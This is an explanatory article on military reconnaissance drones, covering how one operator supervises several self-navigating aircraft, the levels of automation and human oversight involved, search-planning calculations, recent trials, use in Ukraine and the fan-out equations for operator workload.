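# Military reconnaissance with one operator supervising many unmanned aircraft: onboard processing, alerts and the limits of oversight

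## Reconnaissance aircraft, their crews and the move to one operator for many

Military reconnaissance drones are unmanned aircraft that carry cameras, radar and other sensors over areas a commander wants to know about. People on the ground fly them, aim the cameras and work out what the pictures mean, and the larger drones have usually needed at least two people at the controls throughout a flight. Armed forces want one person to supervise several aircraft at once. For this to work, the aircraft have to navigate by themselves and search their own sensor data. The operator then gets short messages about what the software has found instead of continuous video from every camera.

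### From a first sighting to a decision

This work is called ISTAR, short for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. It means finding, watching and identifying things of military interest and reporting them. The following invented example illustrates all four parts.

A commander has to send a supply convoy along a valley road tomorrow and wants to know whether anything threatens it. A drone flies the length of the road, and its camera picks up a truck under the trees beside a bridge. This is reconnaissance, because the aircraft went to answer a specific question about a place. The crew then keep the camera on the truck for two hours and see two more vehicles join it, which is surveillance. NATO's *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* distinguishes the two by time and purpose, with reconnaissance being quicker and more specific and surveillance more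 prolonged. Next comes target acquisition, in which the crew zoom in, recognise the truck as a rocket launcher and work out its coordinates. Finally, an analyst compares the sighting with intercepted radio traffic and last week's reports, and concludes that a rocket battery is moving in to cover the bridge. This conclusion is the intelligence, and after reading it the commander sends the convoy by another road.

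Murray (2016), in *How NATO Makes the Unknown Known*, wrote that surveillance and reconnaissance help to answer what, when and where, while how and why come from combining sources. For example, a drone can show where a launcher is, but not why it is there.

In *ISR versus ISTAR*, Davies quotes a 1971 NATO definition of target acquisition that requires enough detail "to permit the effective employment of weapons". By 2003 the British Army had loosened this and tied the detail to the intended effect. A guided weapon needs a precise position, but a radio jammer may need only the general area, such as "somewhere near the bridge" for the convoy.

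Many forces drop target acquisition from ISTAR and write ISR. Both terms took shape in the 1990s, ISR in Washington and ISTAR in London, and Davies describes a surprisingly bitter argument between their supporters. Critics of ISTAR held that acquiring targets belongs to the operations staff, which runs the fighting, and that intelligence staff should stick to explaining what is there. Others feared that intelligence would shrink to passing positions from sensor to shooter. In 2011 senior British intelligence officials ordered ISTAR out of joint doctrine, but the Royal Air Force and the artillery regiment that flies the Watchkeeper drone kept using it. The distinction matters because the same position report can add to a commander's picture of the area or go straight to a gun battery, where a mistake in it does far more harm.

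### The conventional crew

The Predator, a retired US Air Force drone, shows the usual division of labour. Its basic crew was a pilot and a sensor operator, who sat together in a ground control station and controlled the aircraft by direct radio link or satellite, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)*. The pilot generally flew using a camera in the nose. The sensor operator ran the reconnaissance instruments: a daylight television camera, an infrared camera for the dark, and a radar that produced still images through cloud and smoke. The larger MQ-9 Reaper is also crewed remotely by a pilot and a sensor operator, according to Airman Magazine's *Airframe*. On the Shadow, a much smaller US Army aircraft, one soldier controls the aircraft and another the payload.

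Image analysts, who may work far from the crew, interpret the data, a job the military calls exploitation. NDU Press (2014) described a scenario in which special forces near a border launch a small Raven drone to look at an anti-aircraft missile site under the clouds. The drone sends its pictures to a NATO exploitation centre, where analysts identify the site and may be able to derive coordinates accurate enough for a satellite-guided weapon. NATO demonstrated this and similar scenarios at trials in June 2012. In this scenario, only data links connect the soldiers, the analysts and the pilot who would act on the pictures.

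"Operator" here always means the person who supervises the aircraft and handles the information they send back, not the commander, who uses the result but doesn't operate anything.

### Why forces want fewer people per aircraft

The most obvious motive for assigning many aircraft to one operator is to save personnel. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, noted that the Predator and the Shadow each needed a crew of two, and that the military wanted one person to control several aircraft in order to reduce manning. In an invented example, eight aircraft search for military vehicles. With two-person crews, the search needs sixteen people at the controls at any moment, or forty-eight a day in eight-hour shifts. With one operator supervising all eight aircraft, it needs three a day.

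Having each person supervise several aircraft could also increase coverage without adding staff. A force with sixteen trained people on shift can fly eight aircraft if each needs a crew of two. If each person could supervise two aircraft, the force could fly thirty-two, provided it owned that many and could launch, repair and refuel them.

In the illustrative search, eight cameras running for six hours produce forty-eight hours of footage that somebody has to watch, and people are poor at watching uneventful video for long. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) gives limited human capacity to analyse a growing volume of data as a reason to adopt automation, and names bandwidth as the key constraint on moving large files such as full-motion video. Davies records that the House of Commons Defence Committee was already worried in 2010 about the balance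 between data collection and the processing and distribution of that data. More aircraft with the same kind of video feed would make that balance worse, so plans for one operator to supervise many aircraft nearly always include onboard processing.

The phrase "one operator" usually describes the control station, not the whole unit. The US Army's *Army Unmanned Aircraft System Operations* (2006) counts operators, maintainers and unit leadership as part of an unmanned aircraft system, along with the aircraft, control station, launch gear and trucks. Air Combat Command lists about 55 personnel for a Predator system of four aircraft working round the clock. An earlier Air Force fact sheet, *RQ-/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, lists about 82, with a basic crew of three. The Shadow has two people at its controls and a 22-soldier crew for round-the-clock operation, according to Army Technology.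 If shifts last eight hours, the Predator's two seats account for six of the 55 personnel, so eliminating both seats would leave most of the unit in place.

Software takes over the pilot's steering and much of the sensor operator's searching, but someone still has to judge doubtful images. The meaning of "one operator" depends on whether that operator takes on this job or an analyst elsewhere keeps it.

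### Supervisory control

A person in charge of several aircraft cannot steer them all by hand, so the job becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for automated machines, monitoring them and stepping in when needed. In *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015) describe US Air Force crews as moving from flying aircraft to supervising them. They expect future aircraft to shift between levels of autonomy, from manual remote control to full autonomy, as the situation demands.

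Cummings and colleagues divide the operator's job into nested control loops. The innermost, motion control, keeps the aircraft stable in the air. Navigation takes it from place to place, on time and clear of no-fly zones. The outermost, mission and payload management, covers what the sensors look at and what the findings mean for the task. The operator must also check the aircraft's health from time to time, including its fuel and engine, which is easy to neglect when busy. Failure in an inner loop spreads outwards, so a well-chosen search area is no use if the aircraft stalls. The researchers attribute numerous Predator crashes to operators who were overloaded or gave their attention to the wrong loop.

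Automation therefore has to start with motion control, the innermost control task. Every study of multiple-aircraft control that Cummings and colleagues reviewed had automated it, mostly without saying so. The technology was available on all military drones by 2007, but the researchers believed that some organisations resisted it because of a cultural insistence that a human "fly" the vehicle. The number of aircraft one person can then handle, called the fan-out, depends heavily on how much of navigation and mission management the software also takes over.

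Automation varies widely in degree. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978, which Cummings and colleagues later condensed into six levels. The right-hand column below applies these six levels to one invented decision in the eight-aircraft search: which aircraft should take a second look at a warm shape in a wood.

| Level | What the computer does | Who sends the aircraft (illustrative) |
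|---|---|---|
| I | Gives no help | The operator finds the nearest aircraft on the map and redirects it |
| II | Offers a complete set of options | The operator picks from all eight, listed with arrival times |
| III | Offers a selection of options | The operator picks from the three best placed |
| IV | Proposes one option and carries it out if the operator approves | Aircraft 3 turns once the operator agrees |
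| V | Proposes one option and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time | Aircraft 3 turns after 20 seconds unless the operator objects |
| VI | Decides and acts without the operator | Aircraft 3 turns |

Most of the argument about human oversight concerns levels IV and V. At level IV, also called management by consent, the human is in the loop and nothing happens until a person approves. In one experimental system for unmanned combat aircraft, the software proposed a plan, including routes and targets, and the operator could accept it, reject it or submit another. At level V, or management by exception, the human is on the loop and the system acts unless a person stops it. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles ran in this mode in the Iraq war, where they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had about 15 seconds to veto the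 computer's solution. According to Cummings and colleagues, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training on a very complex system.

Keeping the operator in the loop is not necessarily safer than keeping them on the loop. In the combat-aircraft experiment, operators got used to proposals that were usually right and began to accept them automatically, and simulated attacks on things that were not targets increased. Requiring consent also adds work, since every additional aircraft brings more requests for approval, and Cummings and colleagues point out that these can swamp an operator supervising several aircraft. The experiments they cite disagree about which arrangement performs better. In one line of work, with up to four simulated aircraft, management by consent gave the best performance, awareness and trust. In another, on scheduling the tasks of several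 aircraft, management by exception could improve performance.

One system can use both arrangements. The operator of the eight aircraft might be on the loop for routes, where a wrong turn wastes a few minutes, and in the loop for anything sent to the commander. So "a human is in the loop" means little unless the decision is specified.

### The whole chain

British doctrine divides reconnaissance work into five processes: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that these need not run in strict order. When one operator supervises many aircraft, much of the processing and some of the exploitation move on board, before a person sees the data.

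In the illustrative search, the commander asks what military vehicles are in the 100 square kilometres. The operator turns this into a task by setting the boundaries, the kinds of object to look for and the places to avoid. The eight aircraft search about 12.5 square kilometres each and fly their own routes. On each aircraft, software examines the images as the camera takes them (edge processing). When it finds a likely vehicle, it sends a detection report, a short message giving the object's type, position, time and confidence but no imagery. Information fusion combines the reports, so a truck reported by three aircraft appears only once on the map. Some results trigger an alert, a message that something needs the operator's attention now. The operator checks the finding by calling up a picture or sending an aircraft back, then confirms, corrects or rejects it. Confirmed and corrected findings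 go to the commander, who may move a convoy, ask for a closer look, pass the position to the artillery or do nothing.

Sensor operators used to view everything the camera captured, even if they were tired or distracted, but a supervisor of eight aircraft sees mainly what detection, fusion and the alert rules have let through. If the onboard software misclassifies a truck under a net as a bush, it sends no report or alert, and the operator has nothing to check unless the aircraft stored the image and somebody finds another reason to open it.

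## How one person directs several aircraft that navigate themselves

An operator directing several aircraft specifies what to search, and software assigns each aircraft a part of the search, a route and a height. The operator may draw an area on a map or choose a group manoeuvre that designers stored in advance. In the illustrative search, the software has to turn either kind of instruction into eight separate flights.

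### How long the search takes

A simple formula gives the shortest possible search time:

T = A / (n × w × v)

A is the area, n the number of aircraft, w the width of the strip of ground each aircraft's camera covers (the swath), and v the aircraft's ground speed. In the example search, the area is 100 square kilometres, the swath 0.5 kilometres and the speed 72 kilometres an hour. One aircraft covers 36 square kilometres an hour and needs about 2 hours 47 minutes, while eight need about 21 minutes.

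The swath depends on how high the aircraft flies. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), which uses a language model to plan drone missions, gives the radius of the ground a camera sees as the drone's height times the tangent of half the lens's field of view. With a 60-degree lens, for example, an aircraft gets a 0.5-kilometre swath from about 430 metres up. If low cloud forces the eight aircraft down to half that height, the swath halves and they need 42 minutes.

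The formula assumes that every aircraft spends every minute searching new ground, which never happens. Suppose each of the eight aircraft searches a block of 2.5 by 5 kilometres in five parallel legs of 5 kilometres. Moving between legs adds 2 kilometres, or about 1 minute 40 seconds. If they all take off from one corner of the square, the aircraft with the furthest block must first fly 9 kilometres to reach it, which adds seven and a half minutes. With these illustrative figures, the search ends half an hour after takeoff. Hills make it longer because ridges block the camera's view, and the aircraft may need to fly some legs again from another side. Refuelling matters most when there are few aircraft, because a single one with two hours of fuel could not finish the search in one flight.

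The formula also includes only one camera pass over each place, but a truck can drive into a block ten minutes after the search there ends. To see every spot again every ten minutes, the commander would need 17 aircraft by the same calculation, before allowing for turns.

### From one instruction to eight routes

*Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality control station. The operator wears a headset, stands over a three-dimensional model of the terrain and marks the corners of an area with a hand controller. The operator then picks a task, such as surveillance, and can let a central program, the dispatcher, choose suitable aircraft. The researchers built the station for OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that aimed at swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots.

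The operator can call a play, a stored group manoeuvre with blanks to fill in, instead of building an order from parts. The idea comes from team sports, where a leader names a rehearsed move and the players carry it out. A play sets a goal and some limits, and the software fills in whatever the operator leaves blank. In the illustrative search, the operator might call "search area", draw the square, mark a village as a no-fly zone and leave the rest at its default settings.

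In IMPACT, a prototype US Air Force control station for defending a base, an operator can ask for air surveillance of a building. One program then recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel use, another plans a route around no-fly zones, and a third monitors progress and warns the operator if the vehicle will arrive late (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*). Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) reported in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that one operator could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles with the station.

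A second OFFSET team, in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), separates the work into layers. Its "overhead scan" manoeuvre divides the airspace into regions and sends aircraft to them with "move-to" commands. Each command starts software on the aircraft that estimates its position, plans a path and avoids obstacles. Lower-level programs turn the planned movement into motor commands. The operator deals only with the top layer, so they may first notice a fault lower down when an aircraft doesn't arrive.

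#### Dividing the area

The simplest division is a grid. The planner in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* splits a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres into nearly square cells, one per drone, and places each drone over the centre of its cell, high enough to see all of it. Over a large area, the aircraft have to sweep back and forth instead. To see a whole 12.5-square-kilometre block at once through the illustrative 60-degree lens, an aircraft would have to fly at about 4.8 kilometres, where a truck would fill very little of the picture.

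Blocks of equal size don't always take equal work to search, because some are further away or contain more difficult ground. The search ends only when the last aircraft finishes. *Rolling Horizon Coverage Control with Collaborative Autonomous Agents* (2025) lists several ways to divide an area between aircraft, including one that balances their workloads to shorten the whole job and one that uses hexagonal cells.

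If some aircraft may be lost, it can make sense not to divide the area among them. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers surveys where each point on the map carries some probability of losing an aircraft. Its two strategies are to give groups of aircraft separate sections, or to send every aircraft over the whole area by different paths and at different times.

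Suppose, for illustration, that each of eight aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of being lost before it starts searching. If each is assigned a separate block, an average of 10 square kilometres goes unsearched. Assigning two aircraft to each block reduces that average to 1 square kilometre but increases the search time from 21 minutes to 42. If all eight search the whole area, at least one will almost certainly see each spot, but a full pass takes 2 hours 47 minutes and keeps every aircraft in danger for eight times as long as searching separate blocks. These figures assume that losses are independent. A single jammer could take out several aircraft together, which would reduce the benefit of sending two to each block.

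#### Assigning the aircraft

The planner next has to match aircraft to blocks. It can calculate a value for each pairing, usually distance or time, and find the combination with the lowest total. Sending the nearest free aircraft to each block in turn can give a higher total. For example, aircraft 1 might be 2 kilometres from block A and 3 from block B, while aircraft 2 is 3 kilometres from A and 8 from B. If aircraft 1 takes A, aircraft 2 has to fly 8 kilometres to B, and the total is 10. Swapping them reduces the total to 6. With eight aircraft and eight blocks there are 40,320 possible combinations, which an ordinary computer can compare almost instantly.

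Central task assignment requires one computer with up-to-date information on every aircraft. An auction spreads the work of assigning tasks across the group. *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs* (2024) uses a common type of auction, the consensus-based bundle approach, to share out coverage and patrol tasks. The software on each aircraft scores the available tasks and builds an ordered list, or bundle, of those the aircraft would do best. It sends the scores to nearby aircraft as bids, and they pass the bids on. When two aircraft claim the same task, the higher bid wins. The aircraft can agree on a full assignment this way even if some are out of direct radio contact with each other.

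Each bid should reflect what the aircraft is already doing. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which applies the method to satellites, bases each bid on how much the total score changes when a satellite adds one more task to its bundle. In the illustrative search, an aircraft finishing block 3 could make a strong bid for the adjacent block because it would have very little distance to fly.

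Auctions have their own weaknesses. *Rolling Horizon Coverage Control with Collaborative Autonomous Agents* notes that distributed planners tend to produce short-sighted, greedy paths instead of coordinated ones. If jamming splits the group in two, an aircraft in each half may claim the same block because neither receives the other's bid. An auction is probably also harder for the operator to follow than a central assignment, because the outcome depends on which messages got through and when.

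#### Planning routes and keeping aircraft apart

A drone usually covers its block in parallel legs, the way people mow a lawn. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Algorithms for Unmanned Aerial and Ground Vehicles* (2025), the drone flies straight to the edge of its region, turns 90 degrees, moves sideways, turns 90 degrees again and flies back. The direction of the legs affects the flight time, because the illustrative block of 2.5 by 5 kilometres takes either five long legs with four crossings between them or ten short legs with nine. The ground under a forest patrol is uneven, so the drone cannot rely on the planned height alone and also reacts to obstacles its sensors detect.

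Separate search blocks keep aircraft apart while they search, but not while they cross one another's areas on the way in and out. Walker and colleagues' mission plans usually began with surveillance tasks in separate regions, to reduce the risk of collisions on the way to and from the launch area. The operator started each region's tasks with a separate signal. Planners can also assign the aircraft different heights, but an aircraft sent higher sees a wider strip in less detail, and one sent lower has to fly more legs.

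#### Replanning when an aircraft drops out

*LAEI* (2026), a design for drone swarms under a central "mothership", describes how the swarm can cover the gap left by a failed drone. Each drone regularly sends a short status message, or heartbeat. If a drone's heartbeats stop, the mothership treats it as failed and picks sample points around that drone's destination. It groups these points into as many clusters as there are drones left and makes the centres of the clusters the new destinations. It then shifts the destinations slightly at random and keeps the shifts that improve coverage. Finally, it matches drones to destinations so that they fly the shortest total distance.

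If aircraft 5 in the illustrative search fails halfway through its block, 6.25 square kilometres are left to search. One neighbour could search this area in a little over ten minutes after completing its own block. Seven aircraft sharing it would need only a minute and a half each, but most would spend longer flying there than searching, so it makes more sense to send two or three nearby aircraft. Any pictures that aircraft 5 had stored but not sent would also be lost, even though the first half of its block looks complete on the map.

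Walker and colleagues found that individual failures in the OFFSET exercises repeatedly affected the whole mission, mostly by stressing the operator and taking up attention. They therefore found it too optimistic to say, as developers often do, that a swarm keeps working when it loses single members. Automatic reassignment can fill a gap in the search, but someone still has to find out whether the missing aircraft has crashed and whether the cause threatens the others.

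### Waypoints, tasks and plays

Operators can command a group by setting waypoints for each aircraft, assigning a task for each area, or calling a play for the whole group. The table compares what the operator must do with each method in the illustrative search.

| | Waypoints for each aircraft | Tasks for each area | Plays for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator does | Places the points of all eight routes | Draws eight blocks and orders a search of each | Draws the whole square and calls "search area" |
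| What the operator must know | Every aircraft's position, battery level, radio contact and distance from the others | Which areas matter most and what to look for there | What the play does by default, and when it doesn't fit |
| What the software decides | How to fly to the next point | Which aircraft goes, and by what route | The division of the area, the assignment, the routes and the response to a loss |

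A small experiment shows how demanding the waypoint method can be. In *Ecological Interface for Collaboration of Multiple UAVs in Remote Areas* (2016), Van Lochem, Borst and colleagues asked ten people to monitor distant areas with three to six simulated aircraft. Each aircraft circled one waypoint, which the participant could drag across a tablet. Some areas were beyond radio range of the ground station, so participants had to place other aircraft in between as relays. They earned points for coverage and lost points when an aircraft went out of contact or came too close to another.

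Of the 60 runs, 20 were flawless and seven failed, meaning that participants lost more points than they earned. Most people chose sensible plans, so they understood the problem. They struggled with timing, and found it very hard to tell when a relay's battery would run out. They also often gave the relay job to an unsuitable aircraft, probably because the display offered no overview of the whole group. The researchers blamed part of the trouble on their display, which needed better information on endurance and separation. The five participants with experience controlling drones did about as well as the five students.

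A play takes over most of this bookkeeping, but it covers only what its designers thought of. A "search area" play, for example, is the wrong order when the commander suddenly wants to know about one barn. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) describes a compromise in which the operator starts with a play and gives a single robot a new task when events call for it. Walker and colleagues' station allowed this, and they report that operators often handled large groups early in a mission and individual robots later. With a large group, it can help to wait before sending another order, because if the goal changes while the aircraft are still spreading out, they have to rearrange themselves again and may do worse than if left alone.

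Some newer systems accept instructions in ordinary language. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, the language model can call a separate planning tool to divide the area. When the researchers switch the tool off, the model has to work out the positions itself. An instruction such as "search the valley" does not define the boundary, so an operator would want to see the area on a map before the aircraft leave. Otherwise a misunderstanding could send eight aircraft to the wrong side of a ridge.

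### When the radio link or satellite navigation fails

Hills, distance and jamming can all cut the radio link between the operator and an aircraft. Van Lochem and colleagues note that a small drone beyond radio range keeps flying without the operator's control and may crash. Planners therefore have to decide before take-off what an aircraft should do if it loses contact. It might return home, climb or turn back to regain contact, or finish the search and store its findings. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, describes making drones reroute or return when they meet electronic interference as technically easy.

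Suppose aircraft 6 in the illustrative search loses contact after five minutes. If it returns, most of its block remains unsearched. If it carries on, it may photograph a rocket launcher a minute later, but the operator won't find out until the aircraft comes back into range, perhaps a quarter of an hour afterwards, and the launcher may have moved by then.

While the link is down, the operator cannot recall the aircraft, move its boundary, add a no-fly zone or change the objects it looks for. If a friendly patrol enters the block, the operator cannot send that information to the aircraft. If the aircraft needs approval before it turns for a second look, it has to fly on. If it may turn unless the operator objects, it will turn every time because no objection can reach it, which means an operator who was on the loop at take-off is now out of the loop.

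An aircraft that has lost its link can look the same from the ground as one that has crashed. LAEI's mothership treats missing heartbeats as a sign of failure, so a similar system might send another aircraft into a block where aircraft 6 is still flying. Flying the aircraft at different heights would reduce the risk of a collision, as long as the planner kept the missing aircraft's height free.

Using some aircraft as relays can extend the link, but it leaves fewer to search. If two of the eight only relay signals, the other six need about 28 minutes for the illustrative search instead of 21. In Van Lochem and colleagues' simulation, losing a relay cut off all the aircraft that depended on it, often for a long time.

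Satellite navigation can fail while the radio still works. The aircraft then has to estimate its position another way, such as by dead reckoning, which adds the movements measured by onboard sensors to the last known position. Small errors accumulate. If the error grows by an illustrative 2 per cent of the distance flown, the aircraft is 200 metres from its estimated position after 10 kilometres. With a 0.5-kilometre swath, this is enough to leave a long gap between two legs while the map shows the block as searched. Any truck the aircraft reports will be misplaced by about the same distance. The operator can still send orders, but has to compare a picture with known landmarks to notice the error.

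According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, DARPA's CODE programme had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. DARPA reported this in 2019, so aircraft have been able to continue a joint mission under these conditions for some years, at least on a test range. While communications are down, the commander can influence the aircraft only through instructions given beforehand.

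### Trials and demonstrations

In an early trial in 2022, the British Army used two of the command methods to fly very small drones on Salisbury Plain, with soldiers rather than the manufacturers at the controls. With the Atlas system, one operator controlled four drones from a tablet, manually giving each its own mission. With Elbit's system, one operator tasked six drones that flew autonomous missions, together or separately. The Military Aviation Authority had never before issued a category for a swarm under one operator. An engineer on the project hoped that one person would later control "six, twelve, thirty, forty or more".

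The next British trial used fewer vehicles but combined air and ground ones. *Successful trial paves the way for improved reconnaissance on Army operations*, a government announcement from June 2025, describes how one operator inside a crewed vehicle controlled a drone and two ground vehicles. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran the trial on Salisbury Plain, and Thales designed it. Recognition software on the vehicles detected and classified threats and reported them to the operator. Controlling the machines from a crewed command vehicle was new. Dstl named reconnaissance with drone swarms as a next step.

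Dstl awarded a contract for the first phase of its Software Defined Swarms programme in February 2026. On 28 April the winning consortium flew eight quadcopters in south-east Wales, according to Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026). Operators directed them from a shipping container that stood in for a control centre 80 kilometres behind the front. Eight pilots also stood by, one for each aircraft, as a safety requirement. The company says real operations would not need these pilots. The flight could demonstrate the software, but with a pilot standing by for each aircraft it could not show that the system needs fewer people.

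Companies are making similar announcements. In June 2026 the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics (2026) said that one operator had controlled "numerous" Orbiter aircraft from a single ground station, without handing any of them over to someone else. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* (2026) also attributed its account of the demonstration to the company. "Numerous" is too vague to compare with other trials. Thales was more specific, saying that the first use of its SwarmMaster system in flight trials involves seven aircraft under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* (2026).

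The Army Warfighting Experiment 2026 brought British, American and Australian troops together on Salisbury Plain for three weeks. They launched up to six drones at a time, up from two in earlier exercises, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). An Australian lance corporal described "pretty simple AI software" that sent the drones to a location, divided up the sector, scanned it and returned images. This resembles the illustrative search, but the department gives no figures for the area, the time taken or the number of vehicles missed.

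The main achievement was sharing data between countries. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), information from a British swarm went to a British server, which immediately passed it to American and Australian servers. The three nations took turns flying missions to test this. The troops also had to agree on what a swarm may and may not do, since an aircraft flying for an alliance needs a single set of limits. Next year's experiment should add computer-generated drones to the real ones to reach the size of swarm that an army might use in combat.

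The largest current effort is the US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet on land, at sea and in the air. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced it on 13 January with up to $100 million in awards. Companies compete in increasingly difficult sprints, and any that fails one is eliminated. The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken or written intent into tasks for the vehicles. The general who leads one of the sponsoring groups also wants the human always to understand what the system is doing and why. According to Breaking Defense, each drone now needs at least one trained operator, and the aim is to replace this arrangement with one that a service member without special training could use.

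On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays the announcement, gives no number of vehicles or operators and says that results will follow when the challenge ends. Outsiders therefore cannot yet judge how well the software performs. Demand for such software extends beyond this programme. In October 2026 Shephard's *US military seeks common controllers for drones and robotic systems* reported initiatives in the Army, Air Force, Marine Corps and Special Operations Command.

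As with the Predator, the operator is only part of the unit. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes five roles that the OFFSET team settled on after five large field experiments. A commander set objectives, an operator turned them into swarm manoeuvres, and a health engineer watched the network and dealt with faulty robots. A field operations officer and support staff launched, recovered and repaired the vehicles. The team divided the work this way because each role held about as much responsibility as one person could handle. It expects to need fewer support staff as the technology matures.

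### Use in Ukraine

The best-documented use in war comes from Ukraine, and it involves attacks more than reconnaissance. In September 2025 a Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, quoted an officer whose unit had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer more than a hundred times. The unit usually flew three drones together, one for reconnaissance and two carrying bombs. Other units had flown up to eight, and the company had tested the software with 25. At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

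A planner, an operator and a navigator ran each mission, which would have taken nine people without the software. With three drones, that is still one person per aircraft. If the same team flew eight drones, there would be nearly three aircraft per person. Swarmer's chief executive said that "one pilot can work with many drones", but even in these missions the pilot was part of a team of three.

The same executive told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the company's software. The figure does not show how many of these had one operator directing several drones.

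Observers disagree about how far the practice has spread. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's weapons industry, some writers describe swarms there as in testing and others as in regular use. In RUSI's commentary, Robert Tollast says that nobody has used swarms at any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and he prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for what current technology can do. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. Tollast had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that the Ukrainian missions fell short of what many would call a full swarm, which might mean hundreds of drones reacting intelligently together. A hundred missions with three drones each can be routine for one unit but still involve very few drones compared with the more than 1.5 million that Ukraine built in a single year of the war. In *Drone warfare in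 Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (May 2026) reported clear progress on software that lets drones work together, but found nobody willing to predict when it would come into full use.

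## How many aircraft one person can supervise

In the British Army's 2022 trial, one operator controlled at most six drones. The limit depends mainly on how long each aircraft can operate without attention and how much of the operator's time it needs when it can't. Researchers use these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can effectively control at once.

### The fan-out equation

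Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore a vehicle before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to that level, including the time spent working out what is wrong. Suppose that an aircraft in the illustrative search can fly for 300 seconds before it needs help, perhaps because low cloud has blocked its view. The operator takes 30 seconds to understand the problem and send a new instruction. While that aircraft flies on alone, the operator has time to help ten others, which makes eleven in all:

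FO = NT / IT + 1 = 300 / 30 + 1 = 11

This is a special case of a more general equation. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), started from activity time (AT), which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, and divided it by the interaction time:

FO = AT / IT, where AT = O × IT + NT

O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also working. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering, so O is about 1, but its neglect time is close to zero, so nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so O is 0, but it may then run for months, which gives it a very high fan-out. Setting O to 1 turns the general equation into NT / IT + 1. If each search aircraft has to circle while the operator deals with it, O is 0, and only ten of the eleven are searching at any moment.

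Neglect time depends on the operator as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without a user. They placed a simulated robot at random in a maze, gave it a goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early, and they often set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems. So an aircraft that can fly unaided for five minutes has a shorter neglect time if its operator keeps stepping in before then.

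In the main experiments, groups of eight people competed for prize money. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets hidden in a maze. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 working at once. With robots that could plan a way around obstacles, the average was 5.1, and in a maze with fewer obstacles it was 9.1. A low-resolution display that made people scroll around the maze lowered the average from 5.1 to 4.0. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots reduced their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner.

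A fan-out figure therefore means little unless the terrain, the display and the vehicle's speed are also given. An operator who can manage nine aircraft over flat farmland may manage only five among hills. A faster aircraft finishes its legs sooner but also runs into problems sooner. Fan-out would probably be lower with real aircraft than with the simulated robots, which never crashed. Olsen and Wood point out that people trusted the simulated robots more than they would trust real ones for this reason.

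Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of vehicles. Olsen and Wood break it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. Crandall and Cummings, in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, measure the time spent choosing separately and call it switching time. If keeping track of eleven aircraft raises the illustrative interaction time from 30 seconds to 40, the fan-out drops to eight.

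### Waiting for the operator

An aircraft that needs help doesn't always get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this wait time (WT) to the equation:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Some of the waiting comes from queues. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two aircraft need help at the same time, one has to wait. The rest comes from lost situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who loses it, through overload or through boredom when little is going on, may not realise that an aircraft needs help. An aircraft also waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but the equation already counts that as interaction time.

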